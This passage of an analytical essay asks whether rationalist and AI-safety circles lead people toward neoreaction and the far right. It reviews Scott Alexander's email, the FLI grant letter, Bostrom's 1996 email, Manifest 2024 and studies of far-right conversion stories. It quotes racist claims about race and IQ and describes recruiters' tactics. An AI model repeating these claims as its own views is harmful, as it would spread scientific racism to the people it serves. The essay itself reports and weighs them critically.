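Ten years later, in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander tentatively decided that rebutting neoreaction had not been worth the effort. By his account, the rebuttal brought neoreactionaries to his comment section for years, because they assumed that anyone who took them so seriously must like them. Their enemies made the same assumption and harassed him. He still thought neoreaction was bad and did not regret the content of the rebuttal.

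He also argued that neoreaction appealed to some "decent people" because it was the first place they had encountered a few interesting ideas, such as the observation that rich countries had become bad at building things. He thought they accepted its many terrible ideas too because they did not know how to separate them from the interesting ones. In his view, campaigns for more housing and the study of technological progress have since taken up the better ideas, so people can now discuss them without putting up with monarchists. If he is right, a forum that discusses the same complaints without the monarchism should draw recruits away from neoreaction.

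Some of the converts told their own stories in 2014, when a LessWrong user who had discovered neoreaction through the site asked *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* One man who answered had grown up in Massachusetts and turned conservative before college, out of distaste for the Democrats around him. He suspected that the same urge to be contrary would have made him a Democrat in a Republican town.

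Another writer had been "a good liberal" for most of their life, with liberal family and friends. Their work questioned the sacredness of life, and they had become interested in how groups protect sacred beliefs. Such discussion was welcome on neoreactionary blogs, and the writer cared more about ritual than about ordinary politics. They do seem to have moved into new company, though without quite converting politically. But the interest behind that move began years before they read Yarvin, and the other thinkers they credited, such as the sociologist Émile Durkheim and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, are widely taught at universities.

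A third commenter, who was sympathetic to neoreaction, argued that LessWrong prepares people for it by teaching that the universe has no built-in tendency towards justice, that institutions can fail systematically, and that taboos distort what people say. He said these lessons "mug intelligent social liberals with reality". This is an insider's version of the pipeline theory, and LessWrong does teach these lessons. But he did not name anyone they had converted, and most of the site's readers had absorbed them and remained liberals.

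The thread also shows that a movement can attract a lot of attention on a site where it has few members. One participant noticed that more comments began with "I am not a neoreactionary, but" than came from actual neoreactionaries, and called the subject "catnip" for the community. Another complained that he had heard of the movement only on LessWrong, apart from an article a friend had sent him as a joke. A commenter who appears to be Alexander estimated that there were "like ten of them here total", and predicted that every such thread would persuade more outsiders that the site was full of them. He suggested moving the discussion to the open threads of his own blog, because his reputation was already past saving. His estimate may be too low, since he had reason to play the group down, but LessWrong's reader surveys also found that only a very small share of readers were neoreactionaries.

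### The culture-war thread

Readers of Slate Star Codex had a forum on Reddit, r/slatestarcodex. Its moderators kept arguments about race, gender and party politics inside a weekly "culture war" thread, which became the liveliest part of the forum. In February 2019 Alexander wrote that he had asked the moderators to end the thread because people had held him responsible for strangers' worst comments and the harassment had become too much for him.

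The regulars moved to a new forum, r/TheMotte, and kept the same format. In 2022 they moved again, to their own website, because they feared Reddit might close the forum. By then some had left to found smaller forums, one for people who wanted looser rules and another for people who found the atmosphere too hostile to the left.

Each time the forum moved, participants chose whether to follow. Somebody who read Alexander for the psychiatry would have seen the culture-war thread in passing in 2018, but would have had to look for it by 2022. If the discussion ended further to the right than it began, its members may have changed their minds, or the more liberal ones may just not have followed. By then the forum was also several steps away from AI safety, having grown out of a subreddit about a blog whose author sometimes wrote about AI.

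### The New York Times and the private email

In June 2020 Alexander took down Slate Star Codex because Cade Metz, a reporter at the New York Times, was preparing an article that would print his real name. Alexander had received death threats, dissatisfied readers had called his workplace, and he wanted his patients to know as little about him as possible. He left his job, published his name himself and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. The article appeared in February 2021.

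The article presented the blog as a guide to how Silicon Valley thinks, and connected it with neoreaction and with Charles Murray of *The Bell Curve*. It said Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post. Alexander replied that the post was about poverty and had nothing to do with race, and that the newspaper had put it next to Murray's views on race so that readers would assume he shared them. Critics of the article included the writers Matthew Yglesias and Steven Pinker.

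Alexander was right on the narrow point, because agreeing with someone about poverty does not mean agreeing with them about race. But one acquaintance thought Alexander was misrepresenting his relationship to neoreaction, and published an email Alexander had sent him in February 2014.

In the email, Alexander explains why he thought neoreactionaries were worth his time. The first reason on his list was that "HBD", or human biodiversity, is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He supported this with links to a long post on IQ differences between black and white Americans and a survey of intelligence researchers. He also wrote that people use accusations of racism and sexism to attack groups outside the mainstream, such as atheists and rationalists, and that reactionaries were almost the only people discussing certain problems. He asked his correspondent never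 to tell anyone what he had said about HBD.

*The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, reproduces the full text with a hostile commentary. segyges argues that, given the links, the first item can only mean that Alexander thought black Americans were probably less intelligent for genetic reasons. That is the natural reading, though "partially" and "non-provably" leave it unclear how confident he was. Other parts of the commentary are strained. Alexander mentions in passing that he liked Yarvin's theory that modern poetry is bad because universities expanded. segyges suggests, as one "obvious explanation", that Alexander objected to black people going to college, but nothing in the email supports this.

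The email is stronger evidence than anything in the newspaper article because Alexander wrote it himself and did not expect it to become public. It shows that one of the most widely read rationalists privately took the central claim of scientific racism seriously and hid this. He had also learned from neoreactionaries. He admitted he was bound to confuse their own insights with "insights I learned about through Reactionaries", and thanked a "Michael", presumably Anissimov, for alerting him to a tenfold rise in crime, a figure his own FAQ had already explained away.

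Still, the email does not show that he had converted to neoreaction. It does not argue for monarchy or against democracy, and the FAQ that attacks both positions had been online for months. The email also does not establish where his opinion on race came from. Both of the links about intelligence lead to blogs largely about that subject, which anyone curious about IQ might have found in 2014 without reading neoreactionary writers. In his ten-year retrospective on the movement, he describes himself as "technically against it" and does not mention the email.

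Alexander told his correspondent that he had downvoted a LessWrong comment by a user called Konk, which complained that universities suppress research for political reasons. He considered the comment "correct and important" but did not want it on the site. Defenders of LessWrong often point to how badly such comments did in the voting, but this example shows that a downvote did not always mean disagreement.

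### The dispute over David Gerard

Some of the apparent evidence for a link between rationalists and neoreaction comes from a very small circle of critics. One of them, David Gerard, a long-serving Wikipedia administrator who also helped to run RationalWiki, posted on LessWrong more than three thousand times between 2010 and 2014. He became disgusted with what he saw as the site's tolerance of racists, and he stopped going to meetups after someone brought up race and IQ at one. In his case, contact with these ideas drove him away from the community.

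tracingwoodgrains followed what Gerard did next through years of editing records. He became the main editor of Wikipedia's article on LessWrong and worked to keep neoreaction prominent in it. For a time the article cited a survey in which fewer than 2% of the site's users identified as neoreactionaries, a figure Gerard had added himself. He later removed it. He put in an essay by the writer Adam Riggio, a friend of a friend, about Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Gerard had spent six months helping to research, edit and publicise that book. So the article supported the claim with a source that led back to its own editor.

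He also added references to Breitbart and the German daily Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, both of which traced neoreaction to LessWrong. That claim is false, because Yarvin's blog is two years older than the site. tracingwoodgrains guesses that the German journalist took the claim from one of Gerard's pages, but the newspaper no longer had the notes that would have settled the question.

Gerard also gave Metz background material for the New York Times article. "i sent Metz SO MUCH material", he wrote afterwards, adding that multiple sources backed up every phrase and that the newspaper had toned it down. Wikipedia's editors then barred him from editing articles about Alexander, whom he had been attacking elsewhere for years. On Wikipedia, he had denied any conflict of interest and said he was only following reliable sources. When tracingwoodgrains asked for his side, Gerard declined because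 he could not see it as "any sort of productive use of my time".

Sandifer, one of the critics, writes in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the people who write about Yudkowsky "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily". Her examples include Anissimov and the blogger nydwracu, who also defended neoreaction in the 2014 thread. A reader who otherwise praised tracingwoodgrains's investigation objected that it understated the link. The reader wrote that the TechCrunch sentence might have been accurate once, but that by 2024 rationalists were meeting Yarvin in person at a party he gave around the Manifest conference.

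The investigation seriously weakens any argument that relies on counting the encyclopedia articles, books and newspaper stories that mention the link, because some of these trace back to Gerard. But Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias, Anissimov's job and the introduction to More Right all predate Gerard's campaign, and he played no part in Alexander's email. This evidence shows that rationalist sites hosted neoreactionaries and that a few members became neoreactionaries. Two or three well-known names are not enough to support Sandifer's word "heavily", which would require numbers.

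### Thiel, Washington and the attacks on Coxon

Peter Thiel is the most obvious link between AI safety and neoreaction. He was an early donor to the Singularity Institute, and his venture fund later backed Tlon, the company Yarvin co-founded in 2013 to develop the computing platform Urbit. In a 2009 essay, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". Yarvin boasted in 2016 that he had been "coaching Thiel", but his word is the only evidence for this.

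Thiel was a libertarian long before he gave money to AI research, and there is no sign that the researchers he funded influenced his view of democracy. As his influence on the right grew, he turned against them. In lectures in 2025, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the kind of people who might serve the Antichrist by frightening the world into stopping science.

Yarvin meanwhile became far better known than he had been as a blogger. JD Vance cited him approvingly in 2021, before becoming vice-president. In January 2025 Yarvin attended an inaugural gala in Washington, and Politico described him as "an informal guest of honor" there. He also debated a Harvard scholar. The Hedgehog Review's *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* treats the debate as a contest between two Enlightenments and warns readers not to mistake what Yarvin does well for rationality. Critics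 have called his plans fascist, a label he rejects.

This makes Alexander's verdict that neoreaction was "stillborn" look premature. He had described the movement as "a few hundred very online people LARPing about monarchy" (playing at it) and argued that Yarvin's newer writing no longer deserved the name. The label may have died, but Yarvin gained readers in the White House. He reached them mostly through Thiel's circle, conservative podcasts and television hosts such as Tucker Carlson, and he does not seem to have needed the rationalists at any point in that later career.

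Alexander traces effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, partly to Land's side of neoreaction. He jokes that its members had to drop Land's views on race to make his enthusiasm for homicidal robots acceptable. Accelerationists are among the most vocal opponents of AI safety.

By the time Coxon resigned in 2026, much of the American right saw the AI-safety field as an adversary. Musk called the alarm a "psy op", Thayer suspected a Democratic campaign, and neither treated Coxon's friends as potential recruits.

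The hostility makes it less likely that AI safety leads people to the right today, at least to the part of the right that wants AI built quickly. It has little bearing on 2013, when the field was tiny, Thiel was still on good terms with people in it, and neoreactionaries could expect polite replies on LessWrong.

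## Case reports: race science at conferences and institutions

After 2022 the argument moved from blog comments to organisations that give grants, employ researchers and choose speakers. Critics who link AI safety to the far right usually cite the same few incidents. Two, a grant offer from the Future of Life Institute and an old email by Nick Bostrom, involve people who work on AI risk. The others mostly involve rationalists and effective altruists, though one of those mainly involves a race-science group only loosely connected to either movement.

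### The Future of Life Institute's letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a charity that has worked since 2014 to reduce threats to humanity, mainly from AI and nuclear weapons. In August 2022 its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, sent a letter of intent offering $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up. VICE World News reported that the newspaper had published Holocaust revisionism and promoted "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart to preserve their identities. Before Sweden's election that year, one of its editors urged readers to support the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

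Expo, a Swedish organisation that monitors the far right, obtained the letter through a public records request to the authorities registering the foundation. It sent questions to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 15 December and published its report on 13 January 2023. FLI published its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) five days later.

FLI said that its applications go through seven steps: staff receive a proposal, vet it, decide to fund it, tell the applicant, investigate further, send a binding contract and pay. Nya Dagbladet's proposal passed the fourth step in August but failed the further investigation in November, when staff found an endorsement of ethnopluralism in the newspaper. FLI paid nothing. Its staff had at first thought the newspaper was a right-of-centre critic of the establishment, and had noticed that it opposed stationing nuclear weapons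 in Sweden. FLI added that people now use words like "extremist" so carelessly that many such accusations are questionable.

Some effective altruists thought this account too kind to FLI. Tegmark had written in the letter that the institute "has approved a grant" and would transfer the money "promptly" once the foundation was registered, which sounds firmer than an early expression of interest. In its first response to the news, FLI had also disputed Expo's description of the newspaper as "pro-Nazi", arguing that Sweden's former government had certified the foundation. This defence, made in January, is hard to reconcile with FLI's claim that the newspaper's extremism had shocked it in November. Only FLI's own account supports the November date, although the institute did tell Expo that there would be no grant on the day Expo first asked.

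Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written articles for Nya Dagbladet. Tegmark said that the newspaper never paid his brother, that the grant would not have funded him, and that he planned no further association with it. Nobody has shown that Shapiro played any part in the application. FLI promised to examine the staff and history of unfamiliar applicants more closely.

### Bostrom's email

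Four days before Expo's report, Bostrom published an email he had written as a student in London. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he said he had heard that somebody was looking for embarrassing material in the archives of the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for people interested in future technology. He said he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign.

Bostrom wrote the email in 1996, according to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. He was defending blunt speech and used the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said that, from what he had read, black people probably had a lower average IQ. He denied disliking them, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence.

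In his apology he called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He attributed some differences in ability to unequal education, nutrition and healthcare. He said the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his field and left it to others. Readers who hoped he would reject scientific racism would have found that evasive. He had also written in the 1996 email that he believed the sentence, so it is hard to see how the email could misrepresent his views at the time, unless he meant only the slur and the tone.

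Oxford's philosophy faculty rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". One black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. The university investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology. Bostrom added an extract from this decision to his page, but it does not show how the university reached the decision.

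The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the EA movement, condemned Nick Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and declared that all people count equally. The statement was unpopular on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A copy of the page (Hashim, 2023, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*) shows a score of 5 for the statement and 177 for a reply attacking it. The reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong.

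Habryka objected to the statement itself, so those scores are not clear evidence of support for Bostrom. He called the statement ambiguous, probably on purpose, and denied that equal worth was a core belief of effective altruism, since its followers often discuss whether some minds matter more than others. He added that he would be surprised if all living humans had exactly the same moral weight, though he expected the differences to be small. Other members answered that "count equally" means that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. Habryka was writing about variation among people in general and did not rank races. Still, his reply gives some support to the worry that rationalists tie human worth to ability.

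The Centre later said it had drafted the words for journalists and should not have posted them on the forum. By then the argument had crowded out other subjects, so the moderators opened a *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* to contain it.

### Manifest

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The 2024 edition took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that Lightcone runs. That June, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston alleged in the Guardian that money from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had helped buy the venue, and that the venue had hosted racists and eugenicists.

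Several speakers were at issue. Richard Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. The genetics writer Razib Khan had once sent a letter to the white-nationalist site VDare. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly had published a paper titled "Defending Eugenics". The physicist Stephen Hsu had resigned as vice-president for research at Michigan State University in 2020 after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism. Brian Chau runs a group that campaigns for faster AI development, so he opposes the AI-safety field.

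Habryka replied with a list of factual errors and said that Lightcone had used no FTX money to buy the building. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by an attendee, criticises the Guardian for taking nearly two days to make the necessary corrections. The financial claim did have a basis in a lawsuit, in which FTX's bankruptcy estate alleged that FTX's foundation had wired $1 million towards the deposit. The Guardian's mistake on this point was to report the allegation as established fact.

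None of these corrections concerns who was invited. The Quillette writer addressed the invitations by arguing that Hanania had apologised and now held views close to mainstream liberalism, and that Anomaly used "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices such as screening embryos.

The fullest reply came from one of the organisers, Austin Chen (2024), in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*. Chen had personally invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He invited Hanania for promoting prediction markets and running a forecasting competition with Chen's company. He chose Chau to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Anomaly because he had been impressed by Anomaly's talk on embryo screening. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" but thought it mattered more whether speakers had something to add than whether they had done something discreditable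 in the past.

Chen also listed all 57 speakers on the festival's website, among them the forecaster Nate Silver, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several AI-safety researchers. He guessed that 15–25% of those attending considered themselves effective altruists, and said no EA funder had sponsored the event. Some of his reply supports the critics, though. A couple of months before the festival, the organisers worried that they had too many controversial guests. Chen feared "evaporative cooling", in which provocative people put off reasonable ones and the remaining group becomes more extreme. He looked for "warm, kind and gracious" guests to balance the programme, and admitted he could have looked harder.

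In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee who had enjoyed the event considered the Guardian's report flawed but agreed with its central claim. The writer counted eight special guests who belonged "under the eugenics/HBD label" across Manifest and LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers held at the same venue shortly before. They made up at most 14% of Manifest's special guests.

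The writer was more troubled by the crowd that came to hear them. Its members tested how receptive strangers were to talk about race, often by saying they were interested in "demographics". Curtis Yarvin did not attend but gave a party at his house afterwards. According to the writer, nearly everyone with vaguely racist views went, along with many people who were probably just curious. Some guests idolised Yarvin, while newcomers found the party rather lame. On the EA Forum, someone guessed that more than a tenth of the about 600 people at Manifest, or over 60, were curious about "human biodiversity", but warned that such guesses are unreliable and suggested a survey.

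A black attendee commented on Chen's post that Hanania's presence had nearly kept them away. They walked past someone asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee found many of the provocative guests friendly and felt fine afterwards, but thought plenty of reasonable people would not have. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank wrote that he wants "to talk about forecasting" and stays away because of such guests.

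Habryka said that Lightcone rents the venue to almost anyone who pays enough, perhaps even the AI company teams whose work he most condemns. He thought many claims about human biodiversity were "bunk" but said he would happily discuss them. One critic of the pseudonymous account conceded that Manifest's organisers were by far the keenest of Lighthaven's clients to invite provocative speakers. If so, Manifest's programme reflects the taste of a few organisers at least as much as that of rationalists in general.

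### Moskovitz withdraws

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have been effective altruism's largest donors. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). On 14 June 2024, the foundation decided to stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, according to *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). These included rationalist community-building, but also the welfare of insects and wild animals and research on whether digital minds could matter morally.

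The Guardian's report on Manifest cannot have prompted the announcement, although many people remember it as a response to the scandal. The announcement came two days before the report, and grantees had already heard the news. Moskovitz may still have had the festival in mind, because Hanania's invitation had caused a row the year before.

In comments on the forum, Moskovitz blamed the rationalists' "decoupling norms", the habit of judging an idea apart from its associations. He called rationalists "the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces where they are guests. By "it" he seems to have meant the kind of views people objected to at Manifest, and he cited a forum post from the week before as a stark example. Others had attributed his decision to fear for his reputation. He accepted that reputation played a part but said he cared more about responsibility. He no longer wanted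 to see someone he loathed on a stage "only to discover I paid for the platform".

He also had reasons unrelated to race. Defending unusual grants took energy, and he did not want to spend it on causes he only half believed in, such as insect welfare. He acknowledged that many of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with him and that his decision had had a chilling effect he had not intended. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, which suggests that he was not trying to avoid conservatives as such.

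Moskovitz had paid for much of what he was criticising, so his opinion carries more weight than an outsider's. But he accused rationalists of giving objectionable people a platform, and did not say that the platform had turned anyone into a racist.

### The Human Diversity Foundation

In October 2024 the British anti-racist group Hope Not Hate published an undercover investigation of the people behind Aporia, a magazine that promotes race science. The group's reporter offered to invest in the magazine and spent months gaining their trust. Hope Not Hate concluded that the Pioneer Fund, an old American backer of race science, had relaunched itself as the Human Diversity Foundation, a private company that did not have to disclose its donors.

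The main donor was Andrew Conru, who had given $1.3 million. Hope Not Hate's *Who is Andrew Conru?* (2024) describes him as an early internet entrepreneur from the San Francisco Bay Area who made his fortune from the dating service Adult Friend Finder. People of Color in Tech's *This Tech Mogul Secretly Funded A Discredited Race Science Group* (2024) reports that he withdrew his support when journalists asked about it, saying that the foundation had strayed from non-partisan academic research. According to the World Socialist Web Site's (2024) account of the investigation, his money had supported an operation that cost $600,000 a year and had at least four full-time and six part-time staff. Jared Taylor, the white supremacist whom Munn's YouTube viewer eventually reached, had appeared on Aporia's podcast.

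One of the foundation's leaders told the reporter that he wanted "the elite, the aspiring elite" to read its work, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. To reach a wider audience, the foundation tried to recruit people who already made far-right videos. Hope Not Hate's *HDF’s influencer scheme* (2024) describes how one of them, Edward Dutton, in effect gave up editorial control of his channel in exchange for a salary and better production. The foundation also planned a secret members' club, which Hope Not Hate's *Neo Byzantium* (2024) presents as a way to make money from lonely young men.

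The connection with effective altruism is Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary psychologist. In 2023 she published an essay on the EA Forum arguing that most people endorse some form of eugenics, and it drew many comments, mostly measured. The investigators reported that she worked part-time hosting Aporia's podcast and had written an article for the magazine called "You're probably a eugenicist". A forum user who warned others about this treated the article as further evidence, until someone pointed out that it was the same essay she had posted on the forum. The user said they were not calling her a white nationalist, and agreed with parts of what she had written. But they worried that the wall between a well-meaning provocateur and a neo-Nazi activist seemed "very thin" among people who campaign for genetic enhancement.

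The shared author is one link, and shows that work by a contributor to a race-science magazine could find readers on an EA site. The pseudonymous account of Manifest mentions another, an attendee who had worked extensively with Emil Kirkegaard, one of the foundation's central figures. Neither link shows that the foundation recruited anyone from the forum or the festival.

### Coming in and going out

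In most of these cases, people who already held far-right views, or whose critics say they did, approached a community or were invited by it.

A far-right newspaper asked FLI, an AI-safety charity, for money. Had the payment gone through, it would have helped to spread the newspaper, which would have been bad. But FLI wanted to warn readers of all political views about AI and nuclear war, so any influence it intended was on the newspaper's readers.

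Bostrom's email predates every organisation that critics usually blame. He wrote it four years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute and thirteen years before LessWrong opened, so it cannot show that a rationalist forum changed his mind. It does suggest that ideas about race and IQ were present among the field's intellectual ancestors, as Gebru and Torres argue.

The speakers at Manifest also had their reputations before they arrived. Hanania is the only one whose political beliefs anyone describes as having changed, and he says he moved away from white nationalism years before the festival existed. Many people doubt him. One defender had gone on Hanania's podcast to argue for liberalism to a right-leaning audience, and saw such contacts as a chance to move people toward liberalism.

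Any converts would most likely be found among the ordinary attendees. Someone who came for the forecasting could have met the race-science crowd, got on well with them and ended the weekend at Yarvin's house. That would fit Munn's account of people gradually getting used to harsher spaces. The pseudonymous writer saw people there who were merely curious, but could not know what they believed a year later, and nobody seems to have asked them.

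Other people pulled away. The forecaster stayed at home, and the writer of the pseudonymous account, who felt closer to effective altruism than to the rationalists, wanted more distance between the two. Departures like these can move a group to the right without anyone being converted, as may have happened with the culture-war thread. Suppose 60 of the 600 people at an event are interested in race science. If 200 of the others stop coming, the interested share rises from 10% to 15%, and anyone comparing the two years might conclude that the event had radicalised its guests.

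Inviting such speakers also makes a place less welcoming to the people they disparage, as the black attendee who nearly stayed away from Manifest pointed out.

### How a list like this comes about

Each of these stories became public because somebody was looking for it or feared that somebody else was. Expo, which monitors neo-Nazis, obtained the letter under a Swedish law that gives the public access to official files. Bostrom published his email because he thought an opponent was about to. Hope Not Hate sent a reporter undercover. Nobody did a similar search of other foundations' grant files or other philosophers' old emails, so there is no way to tell from these cases whether the communities are unusual.

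Editors also prefer stories with famous names and surprising combinations. VICE World News opened its report with Elon Musk's donations to FLI, although Tegmark said that Musk played no role in the institute's grants. The Guardian named Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of FTX, in its headline. FLI handled scores of applications that year, but only the one that nearly led it to pay neo-Nazi sympathisers was news. Nobody describes dating websites as a pipeline to the far right, although by far the largest sum that reached race scientists in any of these cases came from a man who made his money in online dating.

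A list of public scandals could also understate the number of converts. The pseudonymous attendee thought the Guardian had missed several people at Manifest, probably because newspapers need strong evidence before they risk a libel suit. The list will also miss anyone who drifts to the far right and keeps quiet about it, as Anissimov did for years.

Some effective altruists still think the pattern is significant. One wrote on the forum that no other community they had belonged to kept having scandals about race science, and reasonably asked why theirs always had something to explain. Another member answered that universities tolerate professors who invite speakers their colleagues find obnoxious. The careers of two of Manifest's speakers partly support this. Hsu had been a vice-president of a large public university, and Anomaly had taught at Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. But a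 university with thousands of staff will almost inevitably employ a few such people, whereas Chen chose most of his guests himself.

For a fair comparison, researchers would choose events without knowing whether the press had covered them. These might include technology conferences, academic meetings, festivals of ideas and other gatherings at Lighthaven, all of a similar size. Raters who did not know which event a speaker came from would then judge every speaker's published views by one definition of scientific racism. If 14% of Manifest's speakers met that definition and 1% of speakers elsewhere did, Manifest would clearly be an outlier.

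The answer would depend on the comparison chosen. Chen notes that several prediction markets attract more right-wing than left-wing users, so a forecasting event with no rationalist ties would help to separate the effect of forecasting from that of the rationalist community. For grants, researchers would need the same kind of records from every foundation, including letters that no public authority holds. To learn whether anyone changed their mind, they would have to survey a random sample of attendees before the event and again a year later, with particular attention to those who had stopped coming.

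## What far-right activists say about how they got there

Nobody followed up with Manifest's guests a year later, but several researchers have collected accounts from people already on the far right of how they got there. These people call their accounts "red pill" stories, after a scene in *The Matrix* in which the hero swallows a red pill and sees the world as it really is. Most of the storytellers are white nationalists or neo-Nazis. None of the collections is about AI-safety researchers, and their best-known evidence about rationalist blogs is one person's story.

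### The threads on The Right Stuff

In the last week of March 2018, forum users on The Right Stuff, a neo-Nazi site, replied to two threads, one about what had brought them into the movement and the other titled "Path here beginning from Gavin", a reference to Gavin McInnes, the alt-lite founder of the Proud Boys. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks American hate groups, analysed the replies in *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* (2018). In them, 74 people described their paths and named 107 people and platforms between them. Each poster could name several, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

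| Influence | Posters | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism, including the politician Ron Paul | 22 | 30% |
| Chan culture (the anonymous board 4chan and its offshoots) | about 17 | 23% |
| Jared Taylor, white supremacist editor | 15 | 20% |
| Taki's Magazine or VDARE, far-right websites | about 12 | 16% |
| Gavin McInnes | about 11 | 15% |
| Milo Yiannopoulos, former Breitbart editor | about 9 | 12% |
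| Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in gaming | 6 | 8% |
| Sam Harris | 4 | 5% |
| Steve Sailer, who writes about race and intelligence | 4 | 5% |
| The Dark Enlightenment | 4 | 5% |

Activists cite libertarianism far more often than the AI-safety community as their route to the far right. One poster said he had followed the "standard libertarian to nazi pipeline", and the site's founder, Mike Peinovich, took much the same route after reading Ludwig von Mises, who was also an early favourite of Yarvin's. The SPLC's article discusses neither LessWrong nor Slate Star Codex. Its chart of influences left out anything that fewer than three posters mentioned, so a blog with one or two mentions would not have appeared.

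Of the posters the SPLC counted, the four who cited the Dark Enlightenment have the closest link to the rationalists' history. One of them wrote that many of the "ideological seeds" of his openness to Hitler came from it. Some had come to it as they left libertarianism. Another poster first heard the word "neoreaction" in a YouTube video about depression, which he watched because he was miserable. From there he went on to the white nationalist Richard Spencer. By 2018, people could evidently find neoreaction without going through LessWrong.

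Harris is a leading figure among the "skeptics", who, like the rationalists, value evidence and are willing to offend people with it. One poster's "biggest stepping stone" led from Harris's work to a blog called Stuff Black People Don't Like, where the poster learned about "race realism, IQ, genetics, bell curves". Critics of the rationalists describe a very similar path, from an interest in intelligence to scientific racism, but this one began with a popular podcaster. Four posters out of 74 is also not many for someone so famous.

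The threads also contain some advice on recruitment. For "objective" types, one user recommended Jared Taylor and a blog about human biodiversity. Another praised Taki's and VDARE for presenting racism in the tone of "we're just being reasonable". So at least some recruiters believe, as Sandifer does, that a mild manner and an appearance of science persuade people who think of themselves as rational. The only evidence they offered was their own conversions.

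One poster's story counts against relying on open debate to defeat bad ideas. He belonged to an online circle of anarcho-capitalists, who want to abolish the state. Some members began arguing that a libertarian society could not work with people of supposedly inferior races. He told them he would show they were wrong, but within a couple of months he agreed with them, and he went back to the speeches of William Pierce, a white supremacist novelist, this time "with an open mind".

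The SPLC's numbers are less precise than they appear. The second thread asked for tips on converting friends as well as for personal histories, and the count for McInnes includes people who only recommended his videos. The thread's title also named him, which may have prompted people to mention him. Some influences didn't change anyone's mind. One man said he had been openly racist since 2010 and valued a pro-Trump forum on Reddit because it led him to more of what he already liked, but a tally of influences doesn't distinguish him from a convert.

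### Leaked chats and livestreams

In 2018 the investigative organisation Bellingcat published *From Memes to Infowars*, a study by Robert Evans of 75 fascist activists. It drew on hundreds of thousands of leaked messages from white supremacist servers on the chat service Discord. Of the 75 activists, 39 (52%) credited the internet with their conversion, and the major online sources included 4chan, the conspiracy outlet Infowars and far-right YouTubers. Many also credited Donald Trump's election, and many had begun with racist jokes that they did not at first mean seriously. According to Raw Story's *American fascists explain how 'ironic racism' acted as a gateway* (2018), Bellingcat warned against blaming any one website, since millions of people had seen the same jokes and boards without becoming fascists.

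The internet features more prominently in a British study. In *Red pill stories*, Tony Karas (2025) examined Patriotic Alternative, a neo-Nazi group founded in 2019. He used software to transcribe 398 recordings of its livestreams and podcasts, about 1,100 hours in all, and searched the text for "red pill", "journey", "awakening" and similar words. With four written accounts from the group's website, this gave him 40 stories, one of them a song. Social media mattered in 33 of the stories, and 27 mentioned YouTube.

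The 40 stories came from 34 people, some of whom told theirs more than once, so a report by Byline Times (2026) was wrong to say that 33 out of 40 activists cited social media. Depending on who repeated themselves, between 27 and 33 of the 34 people (79% to 97%) cited social media, and between 21 and 27 (62% to 79%) cited YouTube. The correction changes little here, but it would matter a great deal for a source that appeared in only one or two stories.

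There are better reasons for caution about the YouTube figure. The group's founder, Mark Collett, has said that it "sort of came out of me doing shows on YouTube", and Karas collected the stories from the group's broadcasts. People who joined a YouTuber's organisation and tell their stories on livestreams are more likely than most fascists to have come to fascism through YouTube. Most of them describe a similar path, from libertarian and conservative commentators to open neo-Nazis. A typical activist remembered passing through "all the different Sargon era", after the anti-feminist YouTuber Sargon of Akkad, and the conservative Ben Shapiro before he reached Collett. None of the stories Karas quotes includes a rationalist blog.

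*Mountains of Evidence* (Marwick and Furl, 2025) has the largest collection, about seven million words of posts from 14 Reddit forums, the social network Gab and 129 Discord servers. The sources ranged from white nationalists to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, and also included support groups for people who had left or whose relatives were involved.

Many of these posters described a single moment of enlightenment, but Marwick and Furl doubt that conversion usually works that way. Even in the stories about one decisive day, the person tended to discover a forum and then absorb its jokes, feelings and supposed facts. Other conversions clearly took years. One Discord user, brought up as a communist, turned first against feminism, then the left and finally mainstream conservatives. Another listed eight stages, from communism through progressive politics and libertarianism to Nazism.

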